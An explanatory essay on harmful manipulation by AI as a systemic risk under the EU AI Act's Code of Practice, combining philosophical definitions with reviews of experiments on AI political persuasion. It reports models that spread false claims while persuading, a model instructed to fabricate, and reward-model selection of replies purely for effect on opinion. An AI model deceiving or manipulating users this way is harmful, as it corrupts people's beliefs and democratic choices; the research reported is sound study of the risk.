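# Harmful manipulation by AI as a systemic risk to decision-making, fundamental rights and democracy

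## What harmful manipulation is and when it counts as a systemic risk

Harmful manipulation is the European Union's term for the risk that advanced AI systems able to converse, argue and adapt to a listener will distort what large numbers of people, or a few powerful ones, believe and do. These systems run on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into products such as chatbots and customer-service software. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known.

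The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and places extra duties on the developers of the most capable models. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show compliance. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, after three drafts, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide, *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation.

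Manipulation is harder to recognise as harm than a poisoned city or a crashed power grid, because people influence one another all the time and most of that influence is legitimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence.

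### Six ways to influence one person

Suppose a man wants his elderly mother to give up driving. *Persuasion* is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication, so it covers anything he says to convince her. If he shows her the optician's report and the bills for three scraped bumpers and lets her judge them, he is using *rational persuasion*, because she can examine the evidence and reject it. If he waits until a near miss has shaken her and then tells her that a grandmother who loved the children would have stopped by now, he is *manipulating* her. He is relying on guilt and timing, which weaken her capacity to reason about the decision.

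He *deceives* her if he tells her that the insurer has cancelled her policy when it has not. Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), treats it as a special case of manipulation. *Coercion* removes options by force, as when he takes the car keys away. He *nudges* her if he moves the keys to an upstairs drawer and leaves a bus timetable by the front door, because he changes the setting in which she chooses but leaves every option open.

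The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to an AI system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) grants that an AI assistant may not be able to literally intend a false belief, but an assistant whose objective is to satisfy its user may still produce statements that lead the user to overrate its help. The Code's glossary, as drafted in March 2025, avoided this problem by defining deception as behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", with no mention of intent.

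It is also hard to say when a nudge is manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, substantially revised March 2026) discusses a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, because patients seem to agree less often when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. Both figures are true, and the surgeon has to present the risk one way or the other. Some defenders of nudging conclude that choosing the helpful wording cannot be manipulative. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse every deliberate use of it. The entry's counterexample is a passenger on a packed subway train who cannot help bumping into people and uses this to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors.

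### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers have tried to identify what makes a guilt trip manipulative when an optician's report is not, and three of their answers recur in writing on AI.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits the surgeon's wording, misdirection, and anything else that works below conscious attention. It fits the mother's case poorly because she knows what her son is doing, as do most targets of guilt trips and nagging. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. The buyers see through the trick but feel its pull anyway. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation stops being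 manipulation once exposed, the natural remedy is to tell victims to look harder, which excuses the manipulator.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account locates the wrong of manipulation in the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. To manipulate someone, on this account, is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for such states. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it fixes on something that hardly matters to the choice, and guilt if it is unwarranted. The mother's guilt trip therefore counts as manipulation. A teenager's nagging for a new phone is harder to classify as manipulation, because the parent who gives in need not believe or feel anything faulty. Noggle's 2025 version adds another kind of mistake, giving in against one's own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether nagging and pressure really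 work by causing this mistake.

Klenk argues that influence is manipulative when the influencer aims at an effect and does not choose the method out of a concern to reveal reasons to the target. The son who would have used either the optician's report or the grandchildren, whichever worked, does not care whether he shows his mother reasons. This indifference makes him a manipulator, even if he means no harm and says nothing false.

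The accounts differ on a case that Klenk takes from commercial web design. A company lets software test several versions of its website on customers and automatically install the most successful one. Suppose that version makes the subscription easy to start and exhausting to cancel, a design known as a "roach motel". Customers notice this and resent it, so the influence is not hidden. Nobody at the company intended to trick anyone, so this is not manipulation under an account that requires an intention to induce a faulty state of mind. Klenk thinks Noggle's revised version has the same gap. Under the indifference account, it is manipulation, because the software chose the design for keeping people paying and not for any reason that a customer could weigh.

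Training a chatbot on whatever answers keep people talking or buying has the same structure as the website example, so the choice of account matters more for AI than for manipulation between people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) offers a legal reading in which manipulation requires an intention to change a decision, an incentive to change it, and deniability for the manipulator. A system that became manipulative during training without anyone intending it would not meet the intention requirement. The accounts also point to different remedies. Disclosure labels address hidden influence. Concern about faulty states of mind calls for checking the content for falsehood and inflated emotion, and concern about indifference calls for asking what the developer optimised the system for.

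Klenk's account also has a difficulty. People dress up for job interviews because it works, and a good suit is little evidence of how a candidate usually behaves. Klenk uses this example against rival theories, arguing that they wrongly classify an innocent influence as manipulation. But it is not clear that his own theory avoids the same result.

Some philosophers have given up on a single definition. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features that cases share to a greater or lesser degree. Akbulut and colleagues draw on Susser, Noggle and Klenk to define manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. This definition is workable in a laboratory, but it has a problem that Klenk sees in composite definitions generally. A measure that removes one ingredient, such as a label that ends concealment, may leave the others untouched,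 and people will still call the whole thing "manipulation".

### Harm in the method and harm in the result

Suppose a son guilt-trips his mother into giving up driving. She may live longer as a result, but most philosophers would still hold that he wronged her a little, because he bypassed her judgement in a matter that was hers to decide. Akbulut and colleagues call this *process harm*, the wrong in the manipulative method itself, whether or not it succeeds. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows when a manipulated person believes or does something against their own interest. A chatbot that tries and fails to frighten a user into buying worthless insurance has done only process harm.

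On their account, manipulation always involves process harm and is therefore wrong *pro tanto*, which means that weightier considerations can override its wrongness. Cohen disputes even this. He counts much everyday tact as manipulation, such as soothing somebody's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go ahead, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. He may be right under so wide a definition, but it leaves open which manipulations are bad, and process harm is one possible criterion.

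Before releasing a model, a company can observe how it behaves in conversation, but the harm to users has not happened yet, and ethics rules forbid causing it deliberately in a laboratory. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure a model's *propensity*, or how often it uses manipulative techniques, as a proxy for process harm. They measure its *efficacy*, or how much it changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group, as a proxy for outcome harm.

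Researchers measure efficacy by randomly assigning people to talk with a model or to a control group, then asking everyone the same question. They attribute the average difference between the groups to the conversation. The difference between two percentages is measured in *percentage points*, so support of 44% in one group and 40% in the other is a gap of 4 points. A *standard deviation* describes how widely answers spread around their average. If it is 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, an effect of 5 is 0.2 standard deviations. When the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to above roughly 58% of it.

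Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either exchanging at least five rounds of messages with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or turning over information cards. In one condition, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a covert goal and told it not to invent facts or deceive. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading material and does not measure the effect of the slant alone.

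Their most important result for definitions is that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a model can manipulate often and to little effect. Opinions can also shift without manipulation. When a participant moves ten points, the researchers cannot tell from the number whether a trick or a good argument was responsible, which they acknowledge by speaking of "persuasive" efficacy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) is less careful and counts any significant shift of opinion as "successful persuasion and manipulation". Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 82.2% and 98.8% on one of its tests. Those figures show how often opinions moved, and neither Susser, Noggle nor Klenk would accept them as rates of manipulation.

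### The definition in the Code of Practice

The Code's three-sentence definition, in Appendix 1.4, begins with risks from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". *Enabling* means that the definition covers a model that helps a campaign team or a foreign intelligence service manipulate people, even if it manipulates no one itself. *Strategic* suggests a goal with a plan behind it, which fits an influence campaign better than a chatbot that flatters its users because training happened to reward it. *Distortion* presumably means moving people away from what they would think or do if they reasoned undisturbed, but the glossary does not define manipulation or persuasion, so it cannot confirm this reading.

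The influence must target "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", which includes a finance minister but not a single swindled pensioner. The wording leaves open whether it covers a product that has a small effect on each of several million people in separate private conversations. Akbulut and colleagues take this case seriously because slight harm to individuals may add up to large harm to a society.

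The word "particularly" comes before both multi-turn interaction (a conversation of several exchanges) and influence that people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect", so these are central cases but not conditions. The wording on detection is very close to that of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, but the drafters treated concealment as typical instead of necessary, which avoided the counterexamples of the cookies and the nagging teenager. The last sentence identifies the risk to democratic processes and fundamental rights, "including exploitation based on protected characteristics". These characteristics are traits such as ethnic origin, religion, disability or age, on which EU law restricts discrimination. An example of such exploitation would be a system that learned to put more pressure on older people.

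That leaves the means, which are "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". Persuasion differs from the other two because it includes accurate arguments that a listener has checked and accepted. A model that used only sound evidence to persuade ten million parents to vaccinate their children would be using one of the listed means on a large population. A narrow reading of the definition excludes this example, because sound arguments distort nothing. But the definition's second sentence also covers "significantly enhancing capabilities for persuasion", with no condition about truth.

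The broad wording is easier to defend as an instruction about what to test than as a definition of manipulation. A developer who tests a model before release is measuring a skill, and cannot know what customers will use it to argue for. True statements can also mislead by selection; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that even purely informational nudges might manipulate through the choice of what to present. Klenk reports that Kenton and colleagues (2021) chose a wide definition because designs that guard against more phenomena should be safer. He replies that an over-wide definition obscures the concept and overburdens designers, and that public health work and government communication depend on effective influence. His reply seems right about the concept, because a definition that counts rational persuasion as manipulation loses the distinction that made manipulation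 objectionable.

Four months earlier, in March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had a longer definition with more conditions.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Behaviour | Behaviour or beliefs |
| Kind of distortion | "Targeted" | "Strategic" |
| Test for an altered decision | People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | None |
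| Test for harm | Significant harm on a large scale, actual or reasonably likely | None within the definition |
| Targets | Persons generally, with high-stakes decision-makers as one example | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Means | Manipulation, including subliminal or deceptive techniques | Persuasion, deception, personalised targeting |
| Large-scale fraud | An explicit example | Absent |
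| Features of the model | Capability and propensity | Capabilities (propensity appears in a separate appendix) |

So the drafters widened the kinds of influence that count and narrowed the set of targets. They also dropped the March draft's presumption that the risk exists unless a developer can rule out, without reasonable doubt, that the model would let a product use manipulative techniques covered by the Act's prohibitions, whatever the product's maker intended. Akbulut and colleagues describe the Code as defining harmful manipulation mainly through harmful outcomes, which fits the March draft better than the text that replaced it.

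Critics of the drafts mostly objected to the discretion given to providers. On the second draft, MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected that providers would have wide latitude to decide when election interference met the threshold. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment from a company that hosts openly available models, similarly objected that the third draft would let developers with commercial interests decide what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant. The final text gives more detail about means and targets but still does not define manipulation itself. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), objected instead that discrimination and privacy were missing from the list of risks that developers must always assess, and the final list still has no separate entries for them. Of the four risks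 on that list, harmful manipulation is the only one whose description mentions fundamental rights or democracy.

### When a risk is systemic

Under Recital 9 of the Code, signatories should resolve doubts about its appendices by considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition of manipulation no longer includes a test for harm, but the recital brings that test back where the appendices are unclear.

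Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code bases three essential characteristics of systemic risk on this definition.

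Of the criteria for a systemic risk, manipulation least clearly meets the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models on the market. If a small free model persuades people as well as the newest one does, manipulation is a risk of AI in general, not specifically of the most advanced models. Hugging Face argued in 2025 that no convincing evidence tied state-of-the-art performance to problems such as misinformation on platforms. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), which Akbulut and colleagues review, partly support this view, since they found that the factual richness of a model's answers mattered more to persuasion than the model's scale. The most advanced models could still be more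 persuasive, however, because they may supply more or better facts. In practice, signatories cannot reopen the question when they identify risks, because the Code already treats all four listed risks as systemic.

Significant impact is easier to establish, since foreseeable effects suffice. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, expressly includes foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes. Spread across the value chain is the easiest to establish, because hundreds of companies may build products on one model, and a manipulative tendency in the model can appear in each product.

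The Code adds six contributing characteristics that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, and manipulation plainly has two of them. It depends on *reach*, because a model can influence only people who see or hear its words, and a popular assistant talks with far more people than an obscure one. (The March draft's list did not include reach.) It is also *asymmetric*, meaning that a few actors can cause disproportionate damage. One operator can use a single set of instructions to run a very large number of conversations at once. The part of the definition about decision-makers is asymmetric by design, since misleading one minister may affect a country.

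The other four depend on evidence. Whether the risk rises with *capability* is the frontier question again, and testers can answer it by comparing older and newer models under the same conditions. A *compounding* risk can set off other risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how manipulative content can erode public trust in sources of information. Another example would be a misled regulator relaxing the rules on cyber security. These mechanisms are plausible but have not yet been measured.

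*Velocity* means that the harm can arrive faster than anybody can respond. An operator can start a campaign in an afternoon, but the campaign may take much longer to change people's views. If one conversation is enough, the views of a population could shift within days of a model's release. If it takes months of daily use, journalists, rivals and regulators have time to notice.

*Irreversibility* needs the same care, because decisions are harder to reverse than beliefs. People who have changed their minds can change them back, and researchers can measure how often this happens by questioning participants again weeks later. But a false impression that lasts only a few days can still affect a vote cast in that time, and countries do not rerun elections because some voters later change their minds.

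## How conversation with an AI changes political beliefs

A single conversation with an AI model can change what many people say about a political issue, and part of the change remains a month later. Much of the evidence on how this works comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political positions.

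### Inside a persuasive exchange

The exchange starts with a *prompt*, a written instruction that sets which position the model argues for and usually how it argues. The participant rates her agreement with the position on a scale from 0 to 100 and writes a few lines explaining her view. The model receives her rating and explanation only if she is in a group that tests personalisation.

Suppose the position is that large British cities should charge drivers to enter the centre, and a participant rates it at 30. The model first argues that a charge would reduce traffic, make the air cleaner and raise money for buses. She replies that this is fine for office workers but would punish hospital cleaners who finish at three in the morning. A leaflet could not respond to her objection, but the model grants that the worry is reasonable and then answers it by naming a city that does not charge at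 night, giving a figure for car ownership among low-paid workers, and citing the cost of another city's night buses. She knew none of this and has no evidence against it. She tries a different objection and gets three more claims in return. After several rounds, she rates the position at 42.

The measured effect is the average difference from a control group who had no persuasive conversation, not her twelve points. It was 9.4 points across the conditions the researchers tested, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

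Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than the message did, and conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points further. Hackenburg and colleagues express these gains as 41% and 52% in the version accepted by *Science*, though the 6.1-point baseline they state for GPT-4o would make the first figure 48%. The comparison does not show whether the gain came from answering people's objections or simply from saying more, because a nine-minute conversation contains far more than 200 words.

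The team questioned some of the GPT-4o participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. An average shift of about ten points would therefore have shrunk to about four.

### Size, training, tailoring and instructions

The study mainly aimed to find out what makes one model more persuasive than another. Scale, measured by the computation used to train a model, was not the main factor. Ten times more computation was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. The relationship was clearest (1.83 points) among openly available models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship among commercial models, for which each developer uses its own secret methods in the final stage of training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 and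 xAI's Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger.

This finishing work, called *post-training*, covers everything developers do to shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size but released seven months apart with different post-training, differed by 3.50 points in a direct comparison. That is more than the 3.19 points that a hundredfold increase in computation would add, according to the team's curve.

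The team then tried two kinds of post-training aimed purely at persuasion. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The second used a *reward model*, a separate AI system trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift a listener. At every turn the main model drafted at least a dozen replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. For two openly available Llama models from Meta, this added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the selection to make much difference.

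The reward model raised the effect of the smaller of the two Llama models from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive system. A group with a modest budget and a small free model can evidently achieve most of the persuasiveness of a leading commercial model, though it needs many recorded conversations to train the reward model. Under the AI Act, however, a systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models.

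Personalisation mattered least. Giving the model information such as the participant's opinions, age and politics, or training it on such data, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, although other research has found more support for tailoring messages. A model that responds to a person's objections as they raise them may already get most of the benefit a personal profile could provide.

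The instructions given to the model considerably affected how persuasive it was. The researchers wrote eight prompts, most of them based on theories of persuasion. One instructed the model to tell stories, another to appeal to the listener's own moral values (*moral reframing*), and another to draw out the listener's views at length before arguing (*deep canvassing*, a technique that human campaigners use on doorsteps). The most persuasive prompt told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points achieved by only telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction.

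### Many claims, and what happens to their accuracy

Because the factual prompt had succeeded, the team counted the checkable factual claims that the model made in each conversation, a measure they call *information density*. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims under the factual prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across all the study's conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among the commercial models.

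These associations are strong, but they don't establish that making more claims causes more persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt that calls for evidence may also change a model's tone or the order of its arguments. The correlation between density and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, but its plausible range was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. The slope of 0.30 is estimated much more precisely.

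The team used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the claims on a scale from 0 to 100. About 81% scored above 50, the team's threshold for "accurate". On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Models were less accurate in the conditions where they were more persuasive. Under the factual prompt, which told models to argue from evidence, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older one but 12.5 percentage points less accurate. Using the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

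In the 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis predicted would be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made an average of 22.1 claims in each of these conversations, and 29.7% of those claims were wrong, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. Participants therefore heard roughly six or seven false claims in a highly persuasive conversation and one in an ordinary conversation.

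Among the openly available models that the team trained uniformly, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy by almost five points without changing persuasiveness. Persuasion therefore does not necessarily require falsehood, and the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy comes from particular ways of pushing a model to persuade. The likeliest explanation comes from David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author, who suspects that a model under pressure to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts to invent them (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

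In the study's one direct test of whether lies help, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive (0.73 points less, within the range of chance). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points over the ordinary factual prompt. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims, which is better evidence that falsehood is a by-product. False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones.

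### Votes in three elections

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues including Rand, tested whether an AI could shift opinions about a presidential candidate, which ought to be harder to change than opinions about a congestion charge. *Nature* published it alongside the *Science* paper. The researchers recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 election and randomly assigned each to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump. They told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the voter's views, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and the voters knew that it would try to persuade them. Each voter exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took roughly six minutes according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway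 voters*.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Waldron puts the first shift at about four times the effect that researchers measured for traditional political advertisements in 2016 and 2020. People who already supported the model's candidate hardly moved.

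The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people and models that argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, with 2,118 people and models that argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. In both countries, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports double-digit shifts on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The pattern suggests that models are most persuasive where people know least, since most Americans probably already knew a lot about Donald Trump by September 2024. But the experiments did not test that explanation, and the countries differ in many other ways.

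People can move a few points on a scale of warmth without changing their vote. When asked how they would vote if the election were that day, about one respondent in 10 in Canada and Poland changed their answer, as did about one in 25 in the United States, according to figures from Rand reported in News Central's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. One in 25 would decide many elections if every voter had the conversation. Outside an experiment, however, voters can end the conversation, and Vargiu and Nai point out that they also hear competing messages from everyone else. About a third of the shift remained after a month, close to the figure in the British experiments.

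Lin and colleagues classified 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations. Here too, supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success, ahead of emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote. They also ran a version in which the model could not use facts, which Waldron describes as far less persuasive. That experiment fills part of the gap in the British evidence because it tested the effect of removing facts. The result is still ambiguous, since a model that can't mention any facts about policy probably converses poorly in other ways.

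Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries, models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models that argued for left-leaning ones. The researchers used an AI fact-checker that they had validated against professionals, and politically balanced groups of laypeople confirmed the result. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, sees a parallel with social media, where researchers have repeatedly found that right-leaning users share more inaccurate claims than left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai attribute the problem to imbalances in what the models "know". Models on both sides had the same instruction to stick to the facts, so voters can get less accurate information from one side without any campaign intending it.

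### Against debating champions

None of these experiments compared the AI with a human persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against expert human persuaders. In each of its first three studies, people rated one of ten British policy positions, held a text conversation with either a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated the position again. The typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. The AIs were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the later work, and were given the factual instruction that had proved most persuasive in the earlier comparison.

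The researchers sought strong human competitors for the AI. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They hired 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them vote on the ten positions to be argued, and paid each of them for about eight hours of research. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations. The best performers among these groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

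| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human had an estimated effect above the AI average in the first two studies. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of humans.

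The coaching trial tested whether people could learn from the AI, as board-game players have. Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The tool also showed them how far they had shifted the other person in each of their earlier conversations, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Their messages became 19% longer and their checkable claims increased by 54%, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change.

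In the first study, a debater's message averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In one condition of the second study, the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and made it wait as long as a human would take to reply. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

This result counts against several common explanations. If the AI won because it understood people better or made cleverer individual arguments, much of its advantage should have survived when it was limited to 55-word messages at human speed. Participants' ratings of their partners support the same conclusion. Under these limits, scores for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned fell by almost 12 points each. Scores for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much, and the AI seemed more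 human than before. Keeping people talking doesn't explain the unrestricted AI's advantage either, because the number of exchanges hardly changed.

The number of checkable claims per conversation, however, fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions in the first two studies, the number of claims predicted almost 90% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the analysis controlled for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI is more persuasive because it can deliver more information. Waldron describes a related experiment that fits this conclusion. Arguments from an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought a human expert had written them, so the machine's authority did not persuade them.

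The number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness, though. The coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, an increase of 54%, so they still made fewer than five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive, so the debaters' claims were each more persuasive on average. The experiment also changed message length and speed together, so it cannot show whether a fast AI with short messages, or a slow one with long messages, would have kept some of its advantage.

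The conditions also favored the AI because humans could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied, as a campaign worker with a file of good answers would. All the persuaders were strangers, and a doctor or an old friend may be more persuasive than a champion debater or an AI. A fourth study looked at real donations to charity rather than opinions.

In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had preregistered the original experiments but not this follow-up. Still, the small remaining effect suggests that a single conversation is more like an unusually effective campaign advertisement than a lasting change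 of mind. It would matter most in the last weeks before a vote, when a third or more of the effect could remain.

### Why earlier studies found a draw

In mid-2025, the literature still suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a plausible range from about −0.05 to 0.09.

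The age of the models explains some of this. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly half of the estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which few people would choose today. The studies also measured different outcomes. Some measured changes in attitude, while others asked people how effective a message seemed.

The format of the studies probably explains more. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single written messages, all under 500 words and most under 200. A human can take as long as she likes to write such a message, and the AI gets no more space than she does. The study with the debaters suggests that humans and AI are equally persuasive when both have the same space and speed doesn't matter. If so, the two bodies of evidence agree more than their headline results do, because the older experiments limited the AI for practical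 reasons in much the same way that the later one did on purpose.

The meta-analysis only partly supports this reading. Taken alone, the difference between single messages and conversations was not statistically significant. It reached about half a standard deviation, in favour of conversation, only when Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for both the model and the subject, and they warn that an analysis with so many factors and only 12 estimates may be fitting noise. Five of the estimates came from conversations, some with fairly recent models, and these did not show a consistent AI advantage either. Unlike those studies, the later ones used a prompt that had performed best in earlier experiments on tens of thousands of people. A model without such an instruction may show only a small part of its potential advantage.

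The estimates behind the pooled average also varied widely, and about three-quarters of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. An average of zero is therefore weak evidence of what a well-instructed model can do in a conversation, and it is not directly comparable with the newer results because the two measure different things.

### Whether persuasion by volume is manipulation

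A model that offers accurate evidence, however much, to somebody who can question it and walk away is engaged in rational persuasion. The Llama model that researchers told to fabricate claims was used to deceive, and the fact that it persuaded no additional people does not change the process harm. Most of the conversations in these experiments fall somewhere between these two clear cases, because the persuader was told to use facts but a fifth or a third of its claims were wrong.

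If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold, then it matters that Lin's participants knew what the model was trying to do, although its errors were not obvious to them. In the study with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. Labelling the speaker as an AI does not show people which claims are false, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive.

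On Noggle's account, whether influence is manipulation depends on whether the influencer was trying to induce a faulty state of mind. The people who wrote the factual prompt were not trying to do that, since they asked for high-quality evidence. But if a campaign learns from these studies that almost a third of the claims produced under its most persuasive settings are wrong, and uses those settings anyway, it can no longer say that the false beliefs were an accident.

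The reward model is the clearest example so far of what Klenk means by indifference. It compared a dozen or more replies and chose one solely for its predicted effect on the listener's opinion. The choice did not depend on whether the reply gave her a good reason, so on Klenk's account the influence is manipulative even when everything in the reply is true. But a debater competing for £1,000 also picks arguments for their effect, and most people would hesitate to call such a debater a manipulator for preparing well. Klenk's theory has the same trouble with this case as with the job applicant in a good suit.

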